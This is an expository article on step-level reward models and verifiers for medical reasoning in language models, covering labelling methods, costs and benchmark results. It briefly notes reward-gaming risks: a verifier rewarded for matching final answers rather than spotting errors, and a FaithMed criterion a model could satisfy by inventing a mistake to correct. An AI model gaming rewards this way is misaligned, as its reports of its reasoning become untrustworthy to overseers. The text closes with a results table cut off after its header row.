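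One example from the paper shows how labels based on retrieved passages can differ from labels based on sampled continuations. A patient has eye symptoms from Graves' disease, an autoimmune disease of the thyroid. Steps 1 and 2 of the trace correctly link the symptoms to the thyroid. Step 5 attributes double vision and eye pain to an overactive sympathetic nervous system, and the trace ends in a wrong answer. One retrieved passage attributes the double vision to autoimmune inflammation around the eye. Given this passage, Gemini accepted steps 1 and 2 and rejected steps 5 and 6, as the medical experts did. Labels based on sampled continuations gave steps 1 and 2 low scores because the continuations ended in wrong answers.

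### How well the labels match expert judgment

Yun and colleagues also compared the labels with expert judgments on 180 steps. Two senior medical students labelled every step independently, and a physician with four years of experience reviewed all their labels and settled disagreements. The table shows the correlation between each set of labels and the expert ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

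| Labels | Easier questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini with documents and answer | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Soft labels from continuations | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Hard labels from continuations | 0.70 | 0.31 |

If the experts and the automatic labels each marked half of the steps as wrong, a correlation of 0.71 would mean they agreed on about 86% of steps, and 0.31 would mean about 66%. Labeling every step correct would match the experts on 50%.

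On the easier questions, hard labels were nearly as good as Gemini's. Gemini's were much better only on questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly less than 10% of the time, where continuations from a sound step usually fail to reach the correct answer, as in the 43% calculation above. A developer who drops these questions might therefore do almost as well with continuation labels, but the PRM would then learn little about difficult cases.

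The evidence is also thin, because the 180 steps come from only six questions, three easier and three hard, with five traces for each. Under the guidelines, the experts also had to mark every later step that relied on a serious error as wrong, so labels within a trace are far from independent. One unusual question among the three hard ones could change the result considerably. The gap is large and consistent with the arithmetic, so its direction is probably right, but the 0.71 figure could easily be quite different with other questions.

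It is also uncertain how well Gemini labelled traces that reach the right answer through false steps. The published labelling instructions describe the task as judging "wrong solutions" and require a 0 for any explanation that does not match the known answer. Yun and colleagues publish no separate instructions for traces with right answers, although their training data include them. A judge given the known answer, whether a model or a physician, may be lenient with a trace that agrees with it.

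A later test was less favourable. On the physician-reviewed errors in *MedPRMBench*, the Med-PRM reward model flagged 83.8% of the wrong steps but often flagged correct ones too.

### Better answers for twenty dollars

Yun and colleagues put the cost of the training labels at less than $20 in Gemini fees, not counting the computing needed to write the traces, search the collections or train the PRM. The training set has about 111,000 examples, according to a later paper on medical verifiers. Even if each had only three steps, paying a physician $150 an hour to label them at one minute per step would have cost more than $800,000.

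The labels were good enough to improve a small model's answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 68.8% of MedQA's four-option questions correctly with a single trace, and 74.9% with self-consistency over 64 traces. The next table shows the results when different PRMs selected from the same 64 traces.

| Source of the PRM's labels | Best-of-64 | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels from continuations | 71.1% | 75.3% |
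| Soft labels from continuations | 72.2% | 75.5% |
| MedS3 | 70.2% | 73.8% |
| Med-PRM | 77.0% | 78.2% |

Only Med-PRM beat self-consistency in both columns. With the other PRMs, best-of-N did worse than a plain vote, which suggests that they often gave their highest scores to traces with wrong answers. In a weighted vote, these mistakes partly cancel out.

Part of Med-PRM's advantage probably comes from its judge's knowledge. Gemini 2.0 Flash alone answered 87.5% of these questions correctly, far more than the small model used for the continuation labels. Yun and colleagues also trained a PRM on labels that a language model made without documents, and it also did better than the PRMs trained on continuation labels. Adding documents improved results further.

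These results are all for small models from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini, a larger model, got 94.0% on the same questions in 2025 without a PRM, so a method that raises an 8B model to 78% is useful mainly to a hospital or company that has to run a small model on its own computers. The comparison between kinds of labels is more likely to hold for newer models than the percentages are.

*MAPLE* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gains from Med-PRM. On MedQA, majority vote got 68.3% of questions right, the weighted vote 69.8%, and best-of-N 71.4%. These percentages match 86, 88 and 90 right answers out of 126, so the weighted vote may have gained only two questions over majority vote, and best-of-N only four.

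Fan and colleagues also used Med-PRM to train the answering model on test questions without an answer key. The weighted vote chose a provisional answer for each question, and the model received a reward for every trace that ended in that answer. Best-of-N accuracy rose to 73.0%, or two more questions answered correctly. Although Med-PRM scores individual steps, the reward depended only on the final answer, so a trace with false steps received the same reward as a sound one that ended in the same answer.

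### Med-TIV, a verifier that searches while it judges

Med-PRM searches once, before judging begins, and uses the same passages to judge every step. A physician would instead read until something seemed doubtful, look it up, and perhaps look up something else because of what she found. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Med-TIV to work this way.

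Med-TIV reads a question and a trace and writes an analysis, during which it can query a search engine at any point and as often as necessary. Each query returns the three best matches from about 24 million passages, mostly abstracts of biomedical papers with some textbook passages, and Med-TIV uses these as it continues its analysis. It then gives a verdict on the whole trace, 1 if it found no errors and 0 if it found at least one. It does not label individual steps, but the written analysis often shows which step it found wrong.

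Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Med-TIV with only one label per trace, marking the whole trace as correct or incorrect. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training makes the more successful ones more likely. Med-TIV judged each trace several times and received a reward when its verdict matched the label and its output followed the required format. If two of five attempts are right, the average reward is 0.4, so training strengthens the two right attempts by 0.6 each and weakens the three wrong ones by 0.4 each. If all five are right or all five are wrong, the model can't learn anything from comparing them, so the researchers replaced such traces until they had 20,000 for each round.

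The labels came from Med-PRM's training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call them human-annotated, but the Med-PRM paper describes no human labelling of training traces. The labels most likely record only whether the final answer was right. If so, Med-TIV was told to look for errors but rewarded for predicting whether the answer was right. It would have earned a reward for passing the anaemia trace and lost one for objecting to the ferritin mistake.

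Med-TIV's worked example fits this concern. A 67-year-old man with bladder cancer hears ringing in his ears a week after his first chemotherapy, and the question asks how the responsible drug attacks the cancer. The trace attributes the ringing to taxanes, which act on microtubules, part of a cell's internal skeleton. Med-TIV began by stating that doctors usually treat this cancer with cisplatin. It searched for cisplatin's side effects, confirmed that they include hearing damage, concluded that the answer should be cross-linking of DNA, and rejected the trace. The verdict was right, but Med-TIV reached it mainly by solving the question itself and comparing answers. It also ruled out free radicals as not commonly associated with hearing damage, which is doubtful because they are a leading explanation for how cisplatin harms the inner ear.

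Med-TIV works well for choosing among a weak model's answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, got 61.0% of MedQA questions right with one trace and 66.4% with self-consistency over up to 32 traces. Accuracy rose to 75.3% when only traces that Med-TIV had passed could vote. In the same test, Med-PRM reached 70.0% and MedS3's PRM reached 64.9%, again below self-consistency. With only four traces per question, which takes much less computing, Med-TIV reached 72.1%.

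The gains were much smaller with better models. Med-TIV raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model in the same family, from 75.3% with self-consistency to 76.0%, or about nine more correct answers out of 1,273. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set of expert-level questions, the 7B model improved only from 12.2% to 16.0%, because a verifier cannot select the right answer if none of the traces contains it.

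Searching seems to have contributed little to these results. In a separate comparison, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one verifier with a search engine and one without. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the traces, accuracy was 69.6% without search and 70.5% with it. When AlphaMed-7B, a medical model, wrote them, accuracy was 76.1% without search and 77.1% with it. In both cases, search added about a dozen right answers, which could be partly chance. Search might help more with unusual cases, because exam questions mostly cover well-known medicine that the verifier may have already learned. The benchmark also scores only final answers, so it doesn't measure whether search corrected false statements that did not affect the answer.

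### What retrieved texts cannot settle

Retrieval should catch errors like the ferritin mistake. Standard textbooks cover how inflammation affects ferritin, and a search about anaemia and ferritin is likely to find a passage that contradicts step 3. Many other steps in a medical trace are harder to check this way.

Sometimes the collection does not contain the relevant text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues warn that theirs may lack recent findings, information on rare diseases and guidelines for particular regions. When a search finds nothing useful, the judge still has to answer 1 or 0, so it relies on what it learned in training. The label doesn't show that no document supported it. With a third label for steps without evidence, a developer could see which ones to send to a physician.

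The search may also miss the right text. Med-PRM builds its query from the question and a whole trace, which had the right answer in training but is chosen at random at test time. If that trace leads to the wrong disease, many of the retrieved passages will probably be about that disease, and statements about it may all be true even though the diagnosis is wrong. Med-TIV can choose its own queries, so it can find evidence on a diagnosis that the trace never mentions, but only if it generates a query about it.

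Medical texts also go out of date. Doctors once recommended daily aspirin to many older people to prevent a first heart attack, but newer guidelines advise most of them against starting it. A collection that contains both recommendations can support or contradict the same step, depending on which passage ranks higher. Dates on the passages would help if the judge considers them. Answer keys can also become outdated. Med-PRM's instructions require a 0 for explanations that do not match the known answer, so an outdated key could override a current guideline.

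Even a current and relevant text may not apply to the patient. For example, a trace about the man with rheumatoid arthritis, whose ferritin is 60 µg/L, might contain the step "A ferritin of 60 is within the normal range, so he is not iron deficient." Almost any table of laboratory values would confirm the first half, but the conclusion does not follow. To reject the step, the judge has to notice the arthritis in the case description, recall that inflammation affects ferritin, and look for a threshold for patients with inflammation. A search for the normal range of ferritin will not prompt it to do any of this.

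*MedPRMBench* treats this as a separate kind of error, in which a step ignores the patient's context. A single 1 or 0 for the whole step does not show whether the model failed to find a passage or failed to apply it correctly. *FaithMed* (2026) therefore uses separate sets of criteria to score how the model acquires evidence, appraises it and applies it to the case.

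## Step rewards from guidelines, radiology reports and evidence-based medicine

A judge that retrieves a textbook passage still has to work out how it applies to the patient. Specialists have already written down some of this reasoning. Treatment guidelines set out which treatment to give for which findings, and radiology reports record what a specialist saw in one patient's images. Evidence-based medicine gives doctors a routine for finding and using research. Researchers have turned each of these into a reward for reinforcement learning.

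### From a guideline to a reference path

A treatment guideline is largely a set of conditional decisions. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides a guideline into three parts: the conditions a doctor checks, rules that compute further conditions from them (such as a cancer's stage from the tumour's size and spread), and a graph that branches on the results. A patient's data determine a path through the graph that ends in one or more permitted decisions.

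Li, Gao and colleagues (*MedGUIDE*, 2025) collected such paths from 55 decision trees of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a US alliance of cancer centres. They left out trees with loops or ambiguous endings, had GPT-4o list every path from root to end point, and checked the lists by hand. They then used language models to generate a fictional patient for each path. In one path, for a form of leukaemia, a patient has a first relapse within six months of treatment, reaches a second remission, can't have a transplant, and receives six cycles of arsenic trioxide. The answer options for each multiple-choice question are the end points of its tree.

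Starting from the guideline path saves much expert time. In *CancerGUIDE*, Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) started from patients instead, and had 13 physicians trace 121 lung-cancer patients through the NCCN guideline. This took 46.5 minutes per patient and, at $500 an hour, cost almost $390 per patient. For MedGUIDE, six experts rated the clinical quality of only 500 of the 16,000 questions, and a model trained on their ratings scored the rest. After this scoring and a language check, 7,747 questions remained. Some weak ones probably got through. In the leukaemia example that Li and colleagues print, the case description already states the plan as six cycles of arsenic trioxide, and then asks which consolidation therapy is appropriate.

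### Two valid paths to one treatment

Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, used MedGUIDE's paths to train a model called GUIDER. It reads a case, writes a path of at most four short steps and then gives an answer, without seeing the guideline. Guidelines often allow more than one route, so the simplest reward, comparing the model's path with the reference path, could penalize a valid path. In Bhatt and Zitnik's example, a British and a Brazilian guideline reach the same recommendation for a sensitive blood test for heart damage through different sequences of decisions.

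Suppose, for illustration, that a guideline lets doctors confirm iron deficiency from either ferritin or transferrin saturation, the share of the blood's iron-carrying protein that is loaded with iron. If both are low in the anaemic woman from the first section, two paths lead to iron tablets:

A: low haemoglobin → small red cells → low ferritin → oral iron

B: low haemoglobin → heavy periods → low transferrin saturation → oral iron

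A haematologist would accept either path. But if A is the reference, B contains only two of A's four steps and loses credit for the other two.

GUIDER compares the model's path with several candidates instead. During training, the same model also plays a second role, the controller, which learns to write the reference path for each case and then samples four candidate paths. Let sₘ be the share of the reference path's steps that candidate m contains, and J the overlap between two paths, measured as the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both together. Leaving out one scaling factor, the reward is

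wₘ = exp(sₘ / 0.2) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / 0.2)

R_path = Σₘ wₘ sₘ J(model's path, candidate m)

R = R_answer × (1 + 0.2 R_path), where R_answer is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

Suppose the controller writes just two candidates, identical to A and B. A contains all the reference path's steps and B contains half, so their weights are 0.92 and 0.08. The table shows the reward for three paths the model might write.

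| Model's path | Overlap with A | Overlap with B | R_path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| A, but with "high ferritin" | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.83 |

A direct comparison with the reference path would have given B 0.33, so averaging over candidates barely raised its score. The candidates' weights depend on how closely they match the one reference path, which restores most of the penalty the method was meant to remove. More worryingly, the path in the last row is medically wrong, because it treats high ferritin as a sign of iron deficiency, yet it scores more than twice as high as the valid path B because it differs from A by a single word. Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that word overlap can miss equivalent steps that are worded differently, and they suggest matching by meaning or with clinicians' help.

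The factor of 0.2 keeps the path reward small but offers limited protection, because training subtracts the average reward of the attempts at a question and divides by their standard deviation. If three attempts follow A, one follows B and all four are right, B ends up at −1.7 and each of the others at +0.6, so training discourages a valid path. These values would be nearly the same if the gap in reward were ten times smaller.

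Multiplying by R_answer means that a path is rewarded only if the answer is right. Bhatt and Zitnik do this because a valid path can still fail to answer the question. For instance, it may end in a diagnostic test when the question asks for a treatment. Without this condition, if all four answers were wrong, the path reward alone would determine which of them training reinforces.

### What GUIDER gained

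Bhatt and Zitnik tested GUIDER on MedGUIDE questions that were not used to train it. Their accuracy score weights each question by 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of answer options, so a five-option question counts 1.6 times as much as a two-option one. GPT-5.4 rated how closely each written path followed the reference path. The table compares ways of training Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba.

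| Training | Weighted accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitate answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| Imitate answers, then reward them | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitate answers and reference paths | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| Imitate both, then reward both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Teaching the model to copy reference paths raised adherence by 18 points but lowered accuracy by 14 points. GUIDER scored highest on both measures. It also beat three other medical training methods, the best of which scored 79.2 for accuracy and 70.4 for adherence.

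GPT-5.6-Sol, a far more capable general model, reached only 70.0 and 67.2. GUIDER probably leads because it is familiar with these 55 trees, which the test questions presumably also use. On other benchmarks the results were mixed. GUIDER scored 22.3 out of 50 on AMEGA-LLM, which grades open-ended answers against a list of clinical criteria, while GPT-5.6-Sol scored 19.1. On CancerGUIDE, GUIDER scored 2.4 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2.3 for the best of the other training methods. On RealMedQA, a set of clinical questions with British guideline recommendations as reference answers, GUIDER scored 1.9 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 2.8. On both of these last two benchmarks, a 2 means the answer is only weakly related to the recommendation.

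Accuracy rose from 77.1 with one candidate path to 80.3 with two, and adherence rose from 70.2 to 72.5. Accuracy stopped improving beyond four candidates. Bhatt and Zitnik take this as evidence that a few candidates capture the variety of valid paths. More candidates might instead help by making the reward a more reliable measure of agreement with the reference path. A single sampled candidate can be poor, which makes the reward noisy, while with four the weights favour whichever is closest to the reference path. Running GUIDER with the reference path in place of the candidates would test this, but the paper does not include that comparison.

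The limit of four steps per path also did better than limits of two or eight, which lowered accuracy to 77.2 and 80.5.

The adherence score can't show whether GUIDER allows valid alternatives, because GPT-5.4 also compared each path with a single reference. No clinician assessed the paths, and Bhatt and Zitnik say clinicians need to do so before anyone can judge clinical safety.

### Steps from radiologists' reports

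Radiologists write down what they see in a chest X-ray and what they conclude, so hospitals already hold many expert observations. *ChestX-Reasoner* (2025) describes a model that learns from them. GPT-4o picked out the findings in each report that were relevant to a question and rewrote them as a chain of steps leading to the answer, which produced about 301,000 steps for 59,000 questions.

The model was first trained to imitate the rewritten traces, then trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for the right format and the right answer. For questions with a rewritten trace, it also received a factuality reward, equal to the share of its clinical observations that agree with the report. If a trace contains five observations and the report supports four, the reward is 0.8. The order of the observations doesn't matter, and two traces that reach a diagnosis through different true observations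 can both get full credit. This avoids much of GUIDER's difficulty with valid alternative paths.

On its own, however, the factuality reward favours cautious traces, because a trace with one true observation scores 1.0. To measure reasoning quality, the researchers therefore also scored completeness (how much of the reference reasoning a trace covers) and effectiveness (how much of the trace is relevant to the diagnosis). They report gains over the base model of 18% in reasoning and 27% in answer accuracy. The factuality reward contributed little, raising the overall score from 0.512 to 0.525. Most of the gains seem to have come from imitating the rewritten traces and rewarding right answers.

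The reports are also less complete than the method needs. If a report doesn't mention a finding, ChestX-Reasoner's pipeline treats it as normal. But a radiologist looking for pneumonia may leave out an old, healed rib fracture because it doesn't matter to the doctor who ordered the image. A model that correctly noticed the fracture would lose credit.

A report rarely explains how the radiologist got from her observations to her conclusion, so GPT-4o had to supply the links between them. The factuality reward doesn't check those links. A trace could contain two correct observations, an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, followed by the false claim that an enlarged heart rules out heart failure, and the reward would still count both observations as true.

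Radiologists rated the reasoning highly, with average scores between 7.25 and 7.97 on a scale from −10 to 10, but averages can hide serious failures. In one reference trace in the paper's supplement, the steps describe four findings as absent, and the answer then lists all four as present. A model that imitates such traces can learn to give answers that its steps don't support.

### Scoring five activities in FaithMed

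Evidence-based medicine describes how a doctor should use research, whatever the disease. *FaithMed* turns the five activities of evidence-based medicine into rewards for a model that can search medical texts. Each step consists of reasoning followed by a search or an answer, and the step's position in the trace determines which criteria apply.

| Activity | Steps it applies to | Example of a criterion |
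|---|---|---|
| Ask | the first | picks out the patient features that decide the answer |
| Acquire | every search | keeps details in the query that would change the answer |
| Appraise | any after a search has returned text | makes only claims that the cited passages support |
| Apply | any after a search has returned text | compares the people in a passage with the patient |
| Assess | the final answer | tests a tempting wrong idea and drops it |

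The researchers developed 26 yes-or-no criteria with clinicians, then had a language model apply them to 300 traces written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. They merged criteria that gave nearly the same results, rewrote those that seldom applied, and removed any that more than 95% or fewer than 5% of the traces met. After three rounds, 15 criteria remained, and a medical expert made the final edits. Criteria that nearly every trace meets do little to separate good steps from bad ones, so removing them makes sense for training, but the rare failures they detect can be dangerous.

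During training, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model from Google, marks each applicable criterion as met or unmet. A step made after a useful search has an easier time than one made after a poor search, so the method compares steps only with others in a similar position. The model attempts each question eight times. First steps form one group, and later steps are grouped by how similar their retrieved text is. If one of three steps in a group compares the passage with the patient, the group average for that criterion is 0.33, so that step gets +0.67 and the others −0.33. The results for all criteria together, rescaled within the group, give the step's advantage:

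A_step = A_answer + 0.05 A_process

A_answer depends on whether the whole trace reached the right answer. Unlike GUIDER, FaithMed also gives process credit to steps in traces with wrong answers, so a well-aimed search can receive credit even if the model later misreads the result.

Over seven benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 56.5% accuracy when training rewarded only its answers and 61.2% with the step rewards. A 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 41.0% to 47.8%. The larger model's accuracy rose from 39.0% to 56.5% on medical calculations, which accounts for more than half of its average gain, but fell from 66.1% to 63.5% on one set of health questions. Giving the process reward to the whole trace added less than a percentage point for either model, so it matters which step receives the credit.

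The process scores also rose compared with the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, from 23.3 to 41.4 for applying evidence and from 9.0 to 19.1 for assessing the decision. Training rewarded the same criteria used for these scores, so the gains show that the model learned to meet those criteria but are weaker evidence that it reasons better.

Several criteria depend on whether a certain kind of phrase appears in the trace. The example under "Assess" requires the model to name a tempting wrong answer, give the evidence against it and change course. A model that diagnoses the anaemic woman correctly from the start fails this criterion, so it could get a higher reward by inventing a mistake to correct. The criterion for cited claims is stricter because the judge has to check each claim, including the direction of the relationship, against the cited passage. The judge would catch the ferritin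 mistake this way only if the model cited a passage for it, because the criterion does not apply to claims made from memory without a citation.

Clinicians helped design the criteria and annotated a few example traces, but the researchers report no comparison between the judge's marks and clinicians' marks. They compared the judge's marks with those of Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model from the same company. The two models agreed on 80% of marks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, but models from the same company may well miss the same errors.

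### When following the document isn't enough

All three methods assume that a trace which follows the document is well reasoned. This assumption fails most clearly when a guideline permits two treatments. For early-stage cancer, guidelines may support both surgery and precisely targeted radiation. *MedPRMBench* includes a criterion that a reward model should give high scores to correct steps on either path. GUIDER can't do this if the answer key contains only surgery, because a trace that ends in radiation gets zero for its answer and therefore for its path.

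MedGUIDE itself may have this problem, counting some answers as wrong that an oncologist would accept. Lu and colleagues had a language model extract the facts of each case, then ran the guideline as an ordinary computer program. On the MEGA-CDP benchmark, where the task is to reach the guideline's conclusion, their method matched the reference 96.3% of the time with one small model, compared with 83.7% for the best method that left the decision to the model. On MedGUIDE the advantage was less than half a percentage point, which they attribute to cases where several answer options remain after the program has run.

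It is less clear how often experts take different valid paths. In CancerGUIDE, two physicians independently traced the same patient in 11 cases and chose the same treatment in seven. Of the four disagreements, two were about whether the patient's earlier care had followed the guideline, one came from an assumption about the patient's history, and one came from a mistake in staging the tumour. None was simply a choice between two equally good paths. Eleven cases are very few, but they suggest that misreading the patient's record may cause as much disagreement as choosing among valid paths.

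Guidelines also change. Bhatt and Zitnik warn that a model trained to follow them can produce fluent but outdated recommendations. GUIDER answers from what it learned in training, so a new guideline requires new paths and retraining. With Lu and colleagues' method, a developer can rewrite the affected rules and test them, and a doctor can see which branch led to a decision.

Patients who don't fit the guideline are the hardest case. Li and colleagues describe the NCCN pathways as broad strategies rather than recommendations for individual patients. They invented each MedGUIDE patient to fit a path, so the training data contain few patients whom no path fits. Real care departs from guidelines for reasons such as patients' preferences and the availability of drugs. Unell and colleagues therefore asked their physicians to mark when treatment had not followed the guideline and why. Whether care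 had followed the guideline was one of the two points on which models differed most from the physicians. FaithMed's criterion on comparing a passage with the patient comes closest to rewarding this judgment, but a trace can meet it just by asserting that the evidence applies.

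## Planted errors and physician review

Guidelines and radiology reports mostly supply correct steps, but a reward model also needs examples of wrong ones. Good models make few mistakes, so a physician who searches real traces for mistakes spends most of her time reading correct steps. A developer can instead plant a mistake in a correct trace, and a physician then only has to confirm that it is wrong.

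### Why confirming is cheaper than searching

Suppose 2% of the steps in a model's medical traces are false and a physician needs one minute per step. She would have to read about 50,000 steps to collect 1,000 false ones, which would take 833 hours. At the same speed, she could confirm 1,000 planted errors in 17 hours. If a developer changes "inflammation raises ferritin" to "inflammation lowers ferritin", she only has to judge whether the new statement is false, whereas if she gets the anaemia trace without a hint, she has to check all five steps and consider what might be missing.

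This saving assumes that the rest of the trace is sound, which somebody has to confirm, but one reading can serve several corrupted versions. If a physician spends ten minutes reading a ten-step trace and one minute on each of eight planted errors, she produces nine labelled traces in 18 minutes, compared with 90 minutes for reading nine unknown traces. The planted errors should also be about as hard to notice as the mistakes models make on their own, which is much harder to check.

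### Steps in a clinical note

In *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) built PRM-Clinic, a dataset of planted errors, and trained a PRM on it. The team, led from Mayo Clinic Health System, worked on AI scribes, which turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a draft note for the medical record. They concentrated on the "assessment and plan", the part where the doctor lists the patient's problems, what she thinks of each, and what she will do about it.

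The team had to decide what counts as a step, because such a note is not a chain of deductions. With physicians' advice, they counted each problem's name as one step and each sentence below it as another. They made the names separate steps because insurers and other doctors rely on the problem list. After each problem, they added a completeness step, which is labeled wrong if something is missing there. Another completeness step covers the whole note, and a final step carries an overall label.

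The completeness steps are useful because a checker that marks individual sentences as wrong can't mark one that is missing. They also help longer notes compete with shorter ones. Wang and colleagues score a note by multiplying its step scores, so every extra sentence lowers the result a little, and a short note that left out half the plan could otherwise outscore a complete one. In one example, a patient has a strained neck after a car accident and the doctor orders an MRI scan. One corrupted note omits the scan, and the PRM gives its completeness step a score of 0.11. The same note also schedules the next visit in a month instead of a week, and that sentence scores 0.007.

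After discussing AI-written notes with clinicians, the researchers settled on four types of error:

- factual inaccuracy, which gets a detail of the conversation wrong, such as left for right
- hallucination, which introduces something that nobody mentioned
- unhelpfulness, which makes a sentence vague or confusing
- incompleteness, which removes a sentence or a whole problem

Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote errors of the first three types, and physicians on the team inspected them. The researchers then swapped these errors into the notes at random and deleted other parts to create the fourth type. They also paraphrased some correct sentences, which should make it harder for a PRM to treat every altered sentence as wrong.

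This produced 9,680 corrupted notes from 1,272 invented conversations. An earlier Gemini model had written the reference notes, in a format recommended by a panel of internists, and the researchers labelled every step in them as correct. Physicians therefore spent their time designing steps and errors, and hardly any of it labelling individual notes. However, any mistake the earlier model made in a reference note went into the training data as a correct step.

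### 98.8% on planted errors, 56.2% on preferences

Wang and colleagues ran two tests of the PRM on notes by a different model, LLaMA-Clinic, each with 80 conversations. In the first, the PRM had to find the reference note among versions with planted errors, and it did so in 79 cases (98.8%). In the second, physicians had already chosen the best of three notes, and the PRM made the same choice in 45 cases (56.2%). Random guessing would match the physicians a third of the time. Gemini Pro 1.5, which had written the planted errors, found the reference note in 75 cases and matched the physicians in 40.

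Much of this gap arises because the two tests measure different things. The corrupted notes in the training data contain almost five errors each, and the researchers corrupted the test notes in the same way. A PRM could miss several errors and still identify the reference note. The three notes that physicians compared may have contained no clear errors, leaving physicians to choose by length or emphasis. Obstetricians and emergency physicians, whom the researchers also asked, often disagreed with the internists about how long a note should be and whether it should address colleagues or patients.

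A PRM can therefore be almost perfect at finding planted errors and still be a poor guide to which note a physician would want to use. The 56.2% does not mean that the PRM misses nearly half of natural errors. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the saved version of the PRM that did best on this same preference test. Versions trained in other ways scored as low as 35.0%. With only 80 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 67%.

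Nine physicians then took part in a reader study to find out which of the two tests better predicts useful notes. LLaMA-Clinic wrote 2,000 notes for each of 40 other conversations. In each of three comparisons, two versions of the PRM each selected the note it scored highest for each conversation. At least three physicians compared the two selected notes without knowing which PRM had chosen which, and the majority preference decided the result.

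| PRMs compared | Preference test | Planted-error test |
|---|---|---|
| Better on both tests, against worse on both | 56.2% and 33.8% | 98.8% and 86.2% |
| Better on preferences only | 55.0% and 43.8% | 91.2% for both |
| Better on planted errors only | 45.0% for both | 96.2% and 86.2% |

In all three comparisons, physicians preferred the notes chosen by the PRM with the better scores, though the preference test seemed to matter more than the planted-error test. The last comparison gives the strongest support for testing PRMs with planted errors. Its two PRMs matched physicians' preferences equally often, but the one that was better at finding planted errors chose better notes. That result comes from a single pair of PRMs and 40 conversations. Because every comparison was between two PRMs, the study doesn't show how much either improves on picking a note at random.

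### Fourteen types of error in medical reasoning

A team at Alibaba built *MedPRMBench* by planting errors in answers to medical questions, and had physicians review every candidate. The work went through six stages:

1. The team collected about 226,000 questions from seven sources and kept those that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly in at most four of eight attempts.
2. They obtained a correct trace for each question. One source, which supplies 57% of the test questions, came with reasoning by experts. For the other six, language models wrote traces until one reached the right answer. Three models then broke the trace into linked statements, such as "biopsy reveals carcinoma", and the team kept the statements that at least two models had extracted and that led to the answer.
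3. The team annotated how serious a mistake in each step would be, and whether later steps depended on it.
4. Language models planted between one and three types of error in the trace. For a safety error, for instance, they chose a step with a high safety rating.
5. A program compared the two versions and marked every step that had changed as wrong.
6. Physicians reviewed both the original trace and the proposed labels.

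The test set has 6,500 questions, each with a clean and a corrupted trace. These traces contain 113,910 steps in total. Another 6,870 questions are for training. About three of the nine steps in a typical corrupted trace are wrong.

Many of the 14 types of error have no counterpart in mathematics. A safety error might be recommending a high dose of an anti-inflammatory painkiller to a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, although the combination can cause dangerous bleeding. A missing-prerequisite error might be sending a patient for a scan with contrast dye before checking her kidney function. A redundancy error might be ordering an abdominal MRI for obvious appendicitis. The ferritin mistake would belong to the most common type, in which a false medical claim replaces a true one.

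### When a physician's correction counts

Eighty-six physicians from hospitals in the top tier of China's accreditation system reviewed 14,982 candidates. For each candidate, one physician judged the original reasoning and the proposed labels, and a checker, almost always a different physician, reviewed those judgments. The checkers made corrections in 17.1% of the records.

Physicians found mistakes in the original, supposedly correct reasoning in 12.2% of the records. The rate was 17.7% for reasoning by experts and 5.3% for reasoning by models. Reviewing the original reasoning was clearly worthwhile, but it took much of the time that planting errors is meant to save.

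Two physicians independently reviewed the same 1,000 candidates and agreed on 84.7% of the step labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69. However, both saw the program's proposed labels, and the analysis counted any label a physician accepted as her own. Two physicians who approved everything without reading it would therefore have reached a kappa of 1. Physicians who labelled the same steps from scratch would probably agree less.

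The handling of corrections is more questionable. Whenever a physician corrected the reasoning or the labels, three language models assessed whether the correction was justified, and it stood if at least two supported it. Otherwise the team dropped the question from the benchmark, as it did with 1,600 questions (10.7%). The models did not assess questions where the physicians accepted everything.

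Under this rule, a physician's approval is final, but her objection needs the support of language models. The team wanted to keep one physician's preferences or excessive strictness out of the labels, and specialists do make mistakes. But the rule can also remove questions that would reveal the models' own errors. If two of the three models accept the false claim that inflammation lowers ferritin, a physician who corrects it is outvoted and the question is dropped. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 voted on corrections and are also among the models tested, so their scores may be too high.

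A third physician could have settled these disputes instead. The review already involved about 32,000 readings, so another 1,600 would have added only 5%. The team could also have published the disputed questions as a separate test, with the physicians' corrections attached.

Errors can remain even after a successful correction, because the team rewrites the clean trace but not the corrupted one. In one published example, a boy has seizures and a positive interferon-gamma release assay, a blood test for tuberculosis. In the clean trace, this result raises suspicion of tuberculosis in the brain, but in the corrupted trace it makes neurocysticercosis, a tapeworm infection, the leading suspected diagnosis. That inference makes no medical sense, yet it isn't marked as an error; only two redundant steps elsewhere in the trace are. A physician probably corrected the original trace, and the old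 mistake remained in the corrupted version. A PRM that flagged the mistake would lose points for a false alarm.

### How many planted errors do models find?

The main score on *MedPRMBench* uses only the corrupted traces. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones. A model that marked every step as correct would score 38.5%, and marking each step by coin toss would score about 49%.

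The team tested nine large models as critics by giving each one the question and the steps and asking it to mark each step as correct or wrong. They also tested Yun and colleagues' Med-PRM and trained their own PRM from the small model Qwen3-8B on the benchmark's training questions.

| Model | Score | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
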